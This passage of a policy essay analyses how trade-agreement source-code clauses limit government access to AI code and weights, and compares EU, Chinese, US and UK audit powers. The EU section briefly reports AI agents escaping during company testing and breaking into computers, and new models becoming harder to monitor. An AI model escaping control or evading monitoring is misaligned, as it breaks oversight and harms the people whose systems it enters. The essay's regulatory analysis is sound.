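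Model weights don't fit the usual definition of source code, which Irion quotes from the Oxford English Dictionary as "a program in a source language". Nobody writes weights in a programming language, and a computer uses them as numbers without compiling them. If anything, they resemble machine-readable object code, which these clauses don't mention.

The industry's own submissions also suggest that model weights are separate from source code. In comments to American trade officials in October 2025, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, objected to forced disclosure of "source code, algorithms, model weights and training data", according to Reuters' *Warren accuses AI firms of trying to curb oversight in trade accord* (2026). If source code already included weights, the CCIA would have had less reason to list them. This is weak evidence,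 though, because lobbyists often name things twice to be safe.

A developer's best argument is that the clause should cover model weights because of its purpose. Governments adopted it to stop other governments from taking valuable software technology as a condition of market access. Much of the value of a modern AI system is in its weights, so a clause that protected a few thousand lines of fairly conventional code but let a ministry take the weights would not achieve that purpose.

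The developer can draw a second argument from Irion's analysis, although it concerns machine learning in general and not weight files. People no longer write all source code by hand, and Irion finds that the ordinary meaning of the term doesn't exclude machine-generated code. So the fact that training produced the weights automatically doesn't settle whether they are source code.

The USMCA gives the developer a third argument that a model's weights are protected, because it also protects algorithms. It defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps" for solving a problem or getting a result. A simple credit model might score applicants with s = 0.7a − 0.3b, where a is income and b is debt. If a programmer types that formula into the program, 0.7 and 0.3 are part of the source code, and the formula is an algorithm expressed in it. A language model is the same kind of thing with a trillion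 numbers instead of two, which programmers keep in a separate file for convenience. It would be strange if moving 0.7 and 0.3 to another file removed their protection.

But the USMCA protects an algorithm only if it is "expressed in that source code", and in practice a large model's weights aren't. The code expresses the procedure f, and a separate file supplies the weights w. If an algorithm included everything a program needs to produce its results, the clause would also protect a navigation program's map or a list of interest rates. The drafters wrote rules about information elsewhere in the same chapter, so they could have protected data here too. A developer could perhaps paste the weights into the source code to gain protection, but a tribunal would probably recognize that motive.

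ICPA takes the cautious view that the USMCA does not expressly address weights or training data. For agreements that protect only source code, the narrower reading, which excludes weights, seems clearly better. Under the USMCA, the developer could reasonably argue that weights are protected but would probably lose. ICPA had found no completed panel report on any part of the USMCA's digital chapter by October 2026, and there is no well-known ruling on a source-code clause in another agreement.

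If the narrow reading is right, these clauses protect an AI system's code but not its weights, which reveal more. A ministry could therefore avoid the clauses by asking only for the weights. To run the model, it might ask for a description of the architecture and write the code itself, or use free software if the architecture is common. It could then demand a permanent copy of a dangerous model without breaking the clauses, even though demanding to read the model's input filter in a locked room might break them.

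### Inspecting code before a sale

A trade agreement's source-code clause is most likely to conflict with a safety audit during conformity assessment. In this process, a regulator sets requirements, an approved body checks the product, and the company may sell it only if it passes. Slot machines go through this before they reach a casino. When the check involves source code, the state has made access to the code a condition of sale, which the USMCA and CPTPP forbid.

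Irion reads the exceptions strictly, as covering regulators and courts that act case by case, after a product is on the market and a particular question has come up. On this reading, a general law requiring certification before sale would conflict with the clause. Irion also notes that the exceptions apply only to demands by government bodies, so they would not help academics, journalists and independent experts, who have done much of the work of finding faults in algorithms.

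In *Protecting procurement's AI gatekeeping role in domestic law, and trade agreements?*, Sanchez-Graells calls this reading debatable. The exceptions also mention regulatory examination, and a less restrictive interpretation seems possible, depending on which bodies count as regulators and how a country organises its pre-sale checks.

The USMCA's wording can support either a broad or a narrow reading of its exception, which allows access for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". Inspections are often routine. A restaurant inspector doesn't need to suspect food poisoning before visiting a kitchen, and if the drafters had wanted to limit access to suspected violations, they could have stopped at "investigation". But the word "specific" suggests a narrower reading, because if every product had to undergo a "specific" examination before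 sale, the exception would cancel the rule.

A regulator could probably reduce the legal risk by letting most models go on sale without a code review. It could publish the criteria for choosing which ones to examine and open a separate file on each. Allowing sales to continue during the examination would be legally safer still, because the review would look much less like a condition of sale. But this would give up the review's main advantage, which is checking a model before anybody depends on it.

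The EU-UK clause supports Irion's reading, at least for that agreement. It applies the general and security exceptions to source-code measures in a certification procedure, which negotiators would hardly have needed to write if the ban did not cover certification. A British or European regulator that demands code for certification therefore has to be ready to justify the demand under those exceptions, unless it can rely on the narrower exception for the safety of users online.

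The India-EU agreement takes almost the opposite approach. Its third paragraph preserves the right of regulators and conformity assessment bodies to require code "as a condition for import, export, distribution, sale or use". They can do so only if they need the code for purposes such as inspection or examination, to secure compliance with laws that pursue a legitimate public objective, and they must guard against unauthorised disclosure. A footnote lists "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" among the legitimate objectives. Another footnote extends the right to non-governmental bodies that exercise powers delegated by the state, so a private laboratory could carry out the review if the government appointed it.

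Kushe nevertheless argues that the agreement leaves India without proactive audit powers, because it allows access to code only once an investigation or proceeding is under way. This is hard to reconcile with the third paragraph. An authority that can demand code as a condition for import can inspect it before the product enters the country, without waiting for an accident. India would still have to pass a law requiring such inspections, since a trade agreement only permits them.

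Kushe's better point is that, besides code, auditors need logs and records of a model's inputs and outputs, which the agreement doesn't oblige companies to keep. India could impose that duty in its own law, because the source-code clause doesn't protect logs. Kushe also suggests that negotiators should have defined a stable unit of audit, meaning a fixed version of a constantly retrained system. That would help anyone checking that the reviewed version is the one in use.

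The agreement is not yet binding. The European Commission sent its proposals for signature to the EU's member governments in September 2026 (European Commission, *The EU-India trade agreement*). In late November the EU's ambassador to India announced that the two sides would sign on 16 December (Times of Oman, *India-EU FTA 'ready' for Dec 16 signing during PM Modi's Brussels visit*, 2026). The European Parliament must then approve the agreement and India must ratify it.

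Trade law handles a similar problem differently for medicines. Regulators routinely make drug companies submit secret test data before they may sell a new drug. The WTO's TRIPS agreement does not forbid this, but it requires governments to protect the data against unfair commercial use and, with some exceptions, against disclosure. Irion considers the extra layer of protection for source code excessive, because TRIPS already provides copyright for it and can protect it as a trade secret, and thinks TRIPS would be a better place to protect it. The India-EU text comes close to the approach for medicines, because it lets the regulator see the secret and focuses on what happens to it afterwards.

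A state can also get access to code by requiring it when it buys software. The USMCA and India-EU digital chapters don't apply to government procurement, so a health ministry could include access to code in a contract for hospital software. Sanchez-Graells expects this route to become more important if Irion's strict reading prevails. It would work best where the state is a large customer, as it is in health care and defence. ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026) defends the USMCA chapter as a whole but counts the procurement exemption among the chapter's flaws. A contract for one hospital system also doesn't give the ministry a right to inspect the chatbots that the rest of the country uses.

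### Three demands under two agreements

Suppose an American developer sells a medical AI system in Canada, so the USMCA applies, and a French developer sells a similar system in India after the India-EU agreement takes effect. Each system consists of source code and a large file of weights.

In the first case, the system recommends a fatal dose, the patient's family sues, and a judge orders the developer to produce the code and weights. Neither agreement should stop the judge. The order isn't a condition for selling anything, and both agreements have exceptions for court cases as long as the court protects the material from unauthorised disclosure. The court might let a sworn expert examine it in a secure room. Under a footnote in the USMCA, disclosing the code in this way doesn't harm its status as a trade secret.

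The USMCA exception lets a court require the developer to make the code available "to the regulatory body", even when the purpose is a court case. Read literally, this would not cover the judge or the family's expert. The wording is most likely careless drafting, and a court order to disclose the code would be lawful anyway if it is not a condition of sale. But a developer's lawyers could use the wording to cause delay.

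In the second case, a law requires every medical AI system to pass an audit by a government-approved private laboratory before sale, and the laboratory may read the source code. Canada would seriously risk breaching the USMCA with this law, because it makes access to the code a condition of sale, the examinations are routine, and the code goes to a private laboratory rather than to a regulatory body, as the exception provides. Canada could reduce the risk by having its health regulator hold the code and select systems for review itself. India could apply the same law to the French system with little risk, provided the laboratory exercises delegated powers and keeps the code secret.

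If the laboratory tested only the weights and the running system, without reading any code, even Canada would probably not breach the source-code clause. This restriction would hinder the auditors little on most safety questions about a language model. They could not read the filters and routing rules, but they could still test how these behave.

In the third case, the ministry wants its own copy of the weights before it will allow the sale. On the narrow reading of source code, neither clause applies, so both countries may ask for the copy. If a tribunal decided that the weights were an algorithm expressed in source code, Canada would lose, because making code available for a specific examination is very different from giving a ministry a copy to keep. India would have a better chance on that reading, because the third paragraph allows it to require the transfer of source code as well as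 access to it, but the transfer has to serve an inspection or a similar purpose. Once the inspection ended, India would find it harder to explain why it still had the copy, and if it had passed the copy to a local developer, it could hardly claim to have protected it.

Other USMCA rules would matter in the third case even if the source-code clause did not. Article 19.4 bars members from treating digital products from another member less favourably than similar products of their own. A condition that applied only to foreign models would break this rule, whatever the ministry asked for. The investment chapter also limits a government's power to make foreign investors transfer technology to someone in its territory, which could help a developer with a Canadian subsidiary. Canada would do best to demand the weights of all powerful models, including Canadian ones, and keep them within the government.

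### Breaking the rule for a good reason

A state that has breached a source-code clause can still defend itself with the agreement's general exceptions. These cover measures necessary for aims such as protecting public morals or human life and health. The state must also avoid arbitrary discrimination and not use safety as a pretext for protecting its own industry. The USMCA takes its general exceptions for digital trade from the WTO's agreement on services.

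The difficult requirement is that the measure be "necessary". WTO tribunals have considered how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it and how much it restricts trade. They also ask whether a less restrictive measure could reasonably achieve the same aim. Suppose Canada demands the weights of an American model because it fears that the model could help someone make a nerve agent. Preventing that is a very important aim, and fine-tuning experiments suggest that access to weights helps auditors find hidden abilities. The United States would answer that Canadian auditors could run the same experiments on the developer's own computers. If that is true, Canada doesn't need its own copy of the weights, and its defence probably fails.

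The third claim in the argument therefore partly depends on the sixth, that no safer route gives as much. As in-place inspection improves, a demand for delivery becomes harder to justify under trade law. A state that relies on the general exceptions would be wise to show that it tried in-place inspection first and to explain what its auditors couldn't do that way.

Irion is pessimistic about these defences. The state that broke the rule has to prove the exception applies. Countries also lack agreed international standards for governing algorithms, which makes it harder to show a particular kind of audit is necessary. Irion thinks a law aimed at high-risk systems has a better chance than a broad one. This seems right, and it would favour a rule for the few most capable models over one for every product that contains AI.

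Security exceptions are easier to use, as Irion also notes. The USMCA exception covers measures that a country itself considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, which leaves a tribunal little to examine. The older WTO exception applies only to certain matters, such as arms, nuclear materials and emergencies in international relations, and in 2019 a WTO panel decided that it could check whether such an emergency existed. A government could plausibly cite security to inspect a model that is good at breaking into computers, but it would have more trouble justifying the inspection of a system that sorts job applications. A country that stretches the exception also has to expect other countries to do the same against its own companies.

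Losing a case would not automatically end the inspections. Source-code clauses bind governments, and normally another government has to bring the complaint. If it wins, it can withdraw trade benefits until the loser changes its rule or offers acceptable compensation. A country that cared enough about AI safety could keep the inspections and accept the tariffs. But tariffs may come before any ruling. During trade negotiations with the United States in 2025, Canada announced that it would drop its digital services tax, and ICPA treats this as a precedent for forcing a repeal without going to a panel.

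### The dispute over the USMCA review

The USMCA requires its members to review it, and companies and their critics have used the 2026 review to argue about AI. The United States declined to renew the agreement on 1 July 2026, according to Brookings' *USMCA fails to renew* (2026). The agreement remains in force, with its source-code clause unchanged, but the members must now review it every year through 2036.

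Industry groups mostly want to keep the clause or extend it. BSA, a software industry association, asks that the USMCA continue to stop governments from requiring companies to hand over technology, including source code, algorithms and trade secrets, as a condition of market access. This overstates what the present clause covers, since it doesn't protect trade secrets in general. A clause that did would almost certainly cover model weights, and perhaps training data and internal test results.

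CCIA (2025) replies to critics that the digital rules have proved durable and flexible enough for governments to change their domestic laws, and that countries have since adopted similar commitments in agreements without the United States. They have, but some of those agreements are more flexible than the USMCA. The EU's texts with India and Australia both give inspectors rights that Canada and Mexico don't clearly have, so they could equally be evidence that the American version is out of date.

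According to Reuters, CCIA described forced disclosure of weights and training data as one of the "threats to the cross-border supply of AI services". *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Negotiations*, by the American consumer group Public Citizen, reports that CCIA wants to bar governments from requesting information about weights as a condition for market access. Public Citizen objects that independent auditors may need this information to check safety claims and find dangerous behaviour. A ban on demanding a copy of the weights would still allow inspection in place, but a ban on requesting any "information about weights" could rule out even a supervised test that reads a model's activations.

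On 22 July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky, both Democrats, wrote to the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer (Office of Representative Schakowsky, 2026). They accused large technology companies of using the review to escape oversight. They argued that the existing clause goes far beyond what companies need to protect their intellectual property, and they wanted a revised agreement to drop it entirely. They also asked Greer to disclose any discussions with the companies about source-code secrecy and to say whether officials had promised it in return for donations to President Trump's causes.

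The clause does make routine inspection legally risky, as the letter argues, but calling AI accountability "virtually impossible" overstates the effect. Regulators can still demand test results, incident reports and documents, and they can query the models. The clause also doesn't protect American companies from their own government, so the USMCA would not prevent California from inspecting the code of a model owned by a Californian company. A law that treated all developers equally could still conflict with the clause when applied to a Canadian or Mexican developer, and a company might try to gain protection by moving ownership of its software to a subsidiary in one of those countries.

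Critics in Canada have similar worries. The Monitor's *CUSMA 2026 reversing Big Tech's power grab* (CUSMA is the agreement's Canadian name) warns that the clause could make it harder for any of the three countries to regulate AI. Canada has more reason to worry than the United States, because many of the AI systems Canadians use come from American companies, and the clause does protect those companies from Canadian regulators.

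Repealing the clause would remove the obstacle to safety inspections, but also the protection against officials who want code for a local competitor. The India-EU exception seems a better model for anyone who wants both inspections and that protection. It would let the three countries inspect code for a stated public purpose before a sale and require them to keep the code secret. Negotiators could also extend the clause to cover model weights, protecting developers from having to hand over copies while giving inspectors a clear right to test models in place.

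Nobody in government has formally proposed this. As of October 2026, ICPA had found no official text on weights from any of the three countries, though it considers a side letter or an agreed interpretation possible. Progress may be slow because Canada suspended its trade talks with the United States in August. The US trade representative is accepting comments for the 2027 review until 12 January.

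## Which AI laws already compel access

Trade agreements limit what a government may demand from foreign companies, but its power to demand anything must come from its own law. The argument's fourth claim, that an importing state can obtain the material, therefore depends partly on existing laws. The European Union has gone furthest and can in principle require access to a model's weights. China requires companies to register chatbots before public release but mostly collects documents. The United States and Britain rely on developers to cooperate.

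### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It applies to companies that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, even if they are based elsewhere (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It has separate access rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or helps run a medical device, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

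National market surveillance authorities, the agencies that check whether products on sale meet EU rules, are the main inspectors of high-risk systems. The current text of their powers is in the European Commission's *Article 74*. Where it is relevant and necessary for their work, the developer must give them full access to the system's documentation and to the data it used for training, validation and testing. Source code is harder to get. The authority has to give reasons for its request, and it must meet two conditions:

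1. It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which cover matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy.
2. It has exhausted the tests and audits it can do with the developer's data and documentation, or these have proved insufficient.

Suppose an authority suspects that a recruitment system gives women lower scores than men with the same qualifications. It first has to study the training data and documents and run test applications through the system. If the tests consistently show the gap, the authority can probably make its case without the code. If the gap appears in only some tests and the documents don't explain why, the authority can ask to see the code.

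This order suits most questions about bias, which auditors can usually answer from a system's outputs. But a developer that wants to keep its code private can dispute both conditions by arguing that the code isn't necessary or that the authority should have tried another test first. The Act doesn't specify how many tests are enough.

Article 74 doesn't mention weights. An authority might be able to get them through the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, which allows access to a product's embedded software when inspectors need it to check compliance. The same regulation lets inspectors buy products under a false identity and reverse-engineer them, and the AI Act allows them to do this remotely. Posing as an ordinary customer keeps the developer from giving the inspector a better-behaved version for the test, but the inspector then sees only what a customer would.

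The Act can also give notified bodies access to trained models. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a government has approved to certify products before sale. Under Annex VII, it can examine the training data, and can run its own tests if the developer's don't satisfy it. If it has tried all other reasonable means and still can't judge whether the system complies, it can make a reasoned request for access to the trained model, including relevant parameters such as weights. Intellectual property and trade secret law still applies to this access.

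Annex VII is the closest thing in EU law to the ministry's demand in the original example, and in several ways it is better. The examiner must apply criteria and reach a decision, and the developer can't sell the system without a certificate. The annex doesn't entitle the examiner to keep a copy of the model.

But few systems will go through it, because developers assess most high-risk systems themselves, including those for recruitment and credit scoring. The Act requires a notified body mainly for some biometric systems, such as face recognition, and for products such as medical devices that already need outside certification. The developer also normally chooses and pays the notified body, so a body that asks for weights too readily might lose customers.

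These access powers have little practical effect yet. In the summer of 2026, the EU adopted a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Until those dates, an authority that asked for source code would have no requirements to check it against.

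The same amendments gave new powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the office now also supervises AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and finance. It is also responsible for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

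The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* reproduces the text of the new powers. The office can enter a company's premises, copy its records and question its staff. It can order the company to provide access to an AI system and explain how it works, and it can appoint outside auditors to help. To get source code, it must meet the same two conditions as a national authority. It may use what it learns only to enforce the Act, so it could not lawfully pass an American company's secrets to a European competitor.

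The power to enter premises covers only those in the EU. An American developer might have lawyers and sales staff in its Dublin office but keep its engineers and the computers that hold the model weights in the United States. The regulator would then have to order the company to provide access from there.

### How trade policy shaped the source-code rule

Before the Commission proposed the AI Act, Kristina Irion warned that the EU's position on source code in trade talks limited its ability to regulate AI in consumers' interests. The University of Amsterdam's *New IViR study says EU position on source code endangers AI regulation* (2021) reports that Irion presented this conclusion to members of the European Parliament and the Commission on 26 January 2021. Much of the legal analysis above comes from Irion's later study of source-code clauses.

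The Commission's trade department also saw a conflict, but wanted to resolve it by changing the AI Act. Irion obtained internal documents through a freedom-of-information request, and Euractiv reported on them in *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI’s source codes*. *Digital Trade Rulez*, in trade analyst Sam Lowe's newsletter Most Favoured Nation, quotes the report at length.

On 9 April 2021, less than two weeks before the Commission published its proposal, the trade department sent a note to the department drafting the Act. The draft gave notified bodies and market surveillance authorities "full" access to source code. The trade department wanted to delete "full" in both places and to specify that notified bodies would get the code only to assess whether a high-risk system complied. It also wanted both groups to keep the code confidential. According to Euractiv, the aim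 was to bring the Act into line with the EU's trade agreement with Britain. The published proposal contained every change the trade department requested.

Lowe presents this as proof that digital trade rules have an effect, and the documents support that. It is less clear how much the changes matter. An authority that needs code to assess compliance can still ask for it, and a duty of confidentiality would have been sensible even without a trade agreement. But the note also includes thanks to the drafters for already amending the rules on technical documentation, so the trade department's influence may have started before this exchange.

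The most restrictive condition in today's Article 74, that an authority must exhaust other methods first, was added after the 2021 proposal, in negotiations between the EU's governments and the Parliament. The note is not evidence that trade rules caused this addition. The negotiations also changed what notified bodies can access, from source code to trained models. This made their access much more useful for modern AI systems, and it may have reduced the conflict with trade law, because weights probably don't count as source code.

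During those negotiations, outsiders struggled to find out what the trade department was asking for. In April 2023 a non-governmental organisation requested the department's documents on the Act. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give full public access* recounts that the Commission withheld two documents entirely and parts of two others, arguing that their release could help the EU's negotiating partners at the WTO and in bilateral talks. The Commission granted wider access in September 2024, after the Act had become law and the public could no longer influence the text.

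In a 2026 resolution, the European Parliament demanded that trade agreements "preserve the technical access needed by regulators to enforce the AI Act", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on Commission to assess impact of trade agreements*. The Parliament can't dictate the terms of trade agreements, but most of them need its consent.

### General-purpose models in the EU

The most capable AI models fall under different rules, which suit a safety audit better. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, if the information the office has gathered isn't enough to tell. It can also evaluate the most powerful models to investigate systemic risks, meaning dangers large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if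 its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An independent scientific panel can prompt an investigation by alerting the office.

The Commission may request access through an API or by other technical means, "including source code". It must state the legal basis and reasons for its request and set a deadline. Unlike Article 74, Article 92 doesn't make source code a last resort. If the office is investigating a systemic risk, it doesn't have to show that the developer's documents were inadequate.

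Article 92 leaves open whether those technical means include weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) specifies that access may include source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission may also ask to inspect and modify the running system's state, and to have every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. All access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation.

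On paper, this would let evaluators read and steer a model's activations, and with an employee's access they could probably fine-tune it too. The regulation doesn't specify whether access to weights means receiving a file or working on the developer's computers. The Commission would have to decide this in each request, because the request must set out the technical means and conditions.

Two rules should make it harder for a developer to undermine an evaluation. The Commission can set minimum standards for how fast the model responds, so that the developer can't comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of tests. It can also make the developer switch off logs that record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer could read the test questions and train the next version to answer them well.

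The Commission can appoint experts to do the work. The AI Act requires them to have technical expertise and be independent of any AI developer. When judging independence, the July regulation requires the Commission to consider shared owners, managers and staff, and any contracts an expert has had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert, and the Commission can dismiss one who loses independence or fails to protect secrets. A past contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, which may be unavoidable because many of the best evaluators have worked for AI developers.

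Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, expressly including source code. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, must keep it secure, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The July regulation extends these duties to the outside experts. A European official who received a model's weights for an evaluation therefore could not keep them indefinitely in case they became useful, whereas the ministry in the original example could.

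A developer can release a model without waiting for the AI Office to evaluate it under Article 92, and the Office will probably never evaluate most models. But in an urgent case, when there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These can include keeping the model off the market.

The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. Refusing access to a model is itself an offence, so a company can't avoid a fine by hiding the evidence. For high-risk systems, national authorities can impose fines up to the same maximum for breaking the main requirements. They can also fine a company up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving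 them misleading information.

### What the EU has done with its powers so far

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The detailed rules for evaluations followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Wilson Sonsini notes that developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office therefore first has to establish which models it can act on.

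The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers and had found the office very cooperative until then. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, what access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with the safety recommendations they receive. More than 30 companies got questions about copyright.

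In October the Commission questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic about similar incidents in the summer. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

In early December, the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could open that month or in January. There is no public sign that the Commission has used Article 92 to examine any model.

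This is not surprising after four months. The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and a regulator would normally want to read a company's answers before asking for its weights. But in an open letter supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, three civil-society groups urge the EU to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk's summary, they object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

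The summer incidents may also show a limit of the Act, because it exempts research and the agents escaped while the companies were testing them. Stanciuc reports that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act covers this. If the experts are right, the EU could have broad powers to inspect a model once it is on sale but much weaker powers while the company is still testing it, even if the model can already break into other people's computers.

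### Registration in China

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has run a filing system for algorithms since March 2022. It covers services that recommend, rank or generate content and could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten working days of launching such a service, a company has to file the type of algorithm, its purpose, a self-assessment of its safety and a short description for the public register. In the public entry for a video app, the company might explain that the app recommends clips based on what a user has watched and liked. This gives users a little information about the app, but not enough for anyone to test it.

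Chatbots face a stricter procedure. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment as well as the algorithm filing. In practice, a company must register its own model before offering it to the Chinese public. It submits a safety assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives officials access to the service so they can ask their own questions.

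The standard list of documents includes neither source code nor weights. This is striking because other governments have accused the country for decades of using approvals to extract technology. Officials can ask for more during an inspection, when a company must explain its training data and how its algorithm works, and provide any technical support they need. The rules require officials to keep trade secrets confidential. Informal requests would be as hard to prove here as they were in the dispute over joint ventures.

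Unlike most AI evaluations, the registration procedure has numerical pass marks. Under a technical document of February 2024, since replaced by a national standard, companies had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. An assessor would draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The company also needed at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the first set and could refuse no more than 5% of the second, so a company couldn't pass with a chatbot that refused everything.

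These pass marks make more sense for offensive or politically unwelcome content, which many of the 31 risks concern, than for rare catastrophes. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass, even if one of them was a working recipe for a nerve agent. The companies also write many of the test questions themselves, although the officials' own tests partly check this.

Chinese registration meets several conditions for an audit, at least for the kinds of content it tests. It has criteria, and a company that fails can't launch its service. But the company does much of the assessment itself or hires someone to do it, and the final examiner is a government office that also enforces censorship. The public learns which services have registered, but not how they scored. Companies that use a model only internally don't have to register it.

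### Voluntary access in the United States

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, calls for a voluntary framework in which developers let the government examine certain powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a classified set of tests will determine which models are "covered frontier models", based on their ability to carry out or defend against cyberattacks. The agencies had until 1 August to define the term and set up the framework. The administration had still not published the framework in the autumn, as Conner noted.

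The order is narrower than the EU's rules because it concentrates on computer security. A model that deceived its users but was bad at hacking might not qualify for review. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) sees the order as part of a shift away from the kind of safety that involves making AI act in line with human values, which a 2023 order had emphasised before Trump rescinded that order.

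Developers can legally refuse to take part, and CRS describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing. Critics call it licensing in practice, which is understandable because the government is both a customer and a regulator of the companies that refuse, and it has other ways to stop a release. CRS notes that the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance. If a developer expects similar treatment after refusing a review, its participation is barely voluntary.

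The order would give developers many of the burdens of a licence without the legal certainty. A licensing system normally has published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal, so a company at least knows what it has to do. The order's tests are classified, so a developer might hand over its model, wait 30 days and hear that officials were worried, without learning exactly what the model had done wrong or what would satisfy them.

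The National Security Agency's role in developing the tests creates a problem familiar from the Russian code reviews, because the agency both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones. The order directs agencies to assess how models might serve offensive as well as defensive operations. Three days after signing it, Trump directed the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. An agency that finds a model unusually good at breaking into computers may therefore hesitate to ask the developer to remove that ability.

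CRS also warns that some developers may decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and that 30 days may not be long enough. Developers that take part may face probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of their own attempts to make it misbehave. The order could therefore give reviewers some outside-the-box access, but it assigns its tasks to federal agencies and gives private auditors no formal role.

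Earlier agreements had much the same limits. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, had arranged to receive major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after their public release. According to CRS, these agreements didn't provide for public information about the tests or include all the leading developers. Some members of Congress want to require certain models to be evaluated before release, and CRS mentions a bill and a discussion draft on the subject. Any such law would give the United States, as a home government, access to many of the models that importing states want to examine.

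### Britain's institute without powers

Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the best-known government body for testing AI models, but developers have no legal duty to let it test anything. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety. The second is the lack of statutory powers for access to models. The committee praises the institute's work but points out that it is not a regulator and depends on voluntary cooperation and on its access to talent.

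According to the committee, voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that a company will tell it about an incident, or that anything will happen if the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees. In the autumn, the White House briefly asked American companies to hold models back from British testers, which showed how easily pre-release access can fail.

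A right of access would close only one of the gaps. The committee also found that Britain lacks definitions of acceptable risk, independent verification of developers' safety claims, and any power to restrict or halt the use of a model. If Parliament gave the institute a right to examine models and nothing else changed, the institute could only publish a warning when it found a serious danger. The committee therefore wants a wider set of laws, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

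The government has been more cautious about legislation. In December 2026, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. Britain could seek agreement on such principles when it holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The committee is also collecting evidence on an international convention, but its report mainly concerns what the government should do at home in the short and medium term.

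There is a reasonable case for the government's order. Most of the leading models come from American and Chinese companies, which the committee itself describes as outside the UK's jurisdiction. A British law could make access a condition of selling in Britain, but a developer might decide that selling there wasn't worth granting access, or might cooperate less willingly than it does now. The voluntary approach has given the institute early access to several important models, but the government can't rely on that access when a company or another government has a reason to withdraw it.

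### The four systems compared

| | What examiners can reach | Who gets access | Before or after sale | Outside auditors | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (main duties start in December 2027) | Documents and training data first. As a last resort, source code for authorities and trained models for notified bodies | National authorities, the AI Office and notified bodies | Notified bodies before sale, authorities mainly after | Yes. Notified bodies certify some systems, and the AI Office can appoint auditors | No general duty to publish audit findings |
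| EU, general-purpose models | Anything from an API to weights and hosting infrastructure | The AI Office | Usually after release, though an urgent order can block a release | Yes, if the Commission appoints them | No duty to publish an evaluation |
| China, public generative AI services | Registration documents and a working service to question | The Cyberspace Administration and its local offices | Before launch | Companies may hire an assessor but don't have to | Names of registered services, but no scores |
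| United States, Executive Order 14409 | The model, for up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | Federal agencies, mainly concerned with security | Before release to other trusted partners | No formal role | The tests that decide which models count are classified |
| Britain | Whatever the developer agrees to share | The AI Security Institute | Often before release | The institute is itself an outside evaluator | Some, at the institute's choice |

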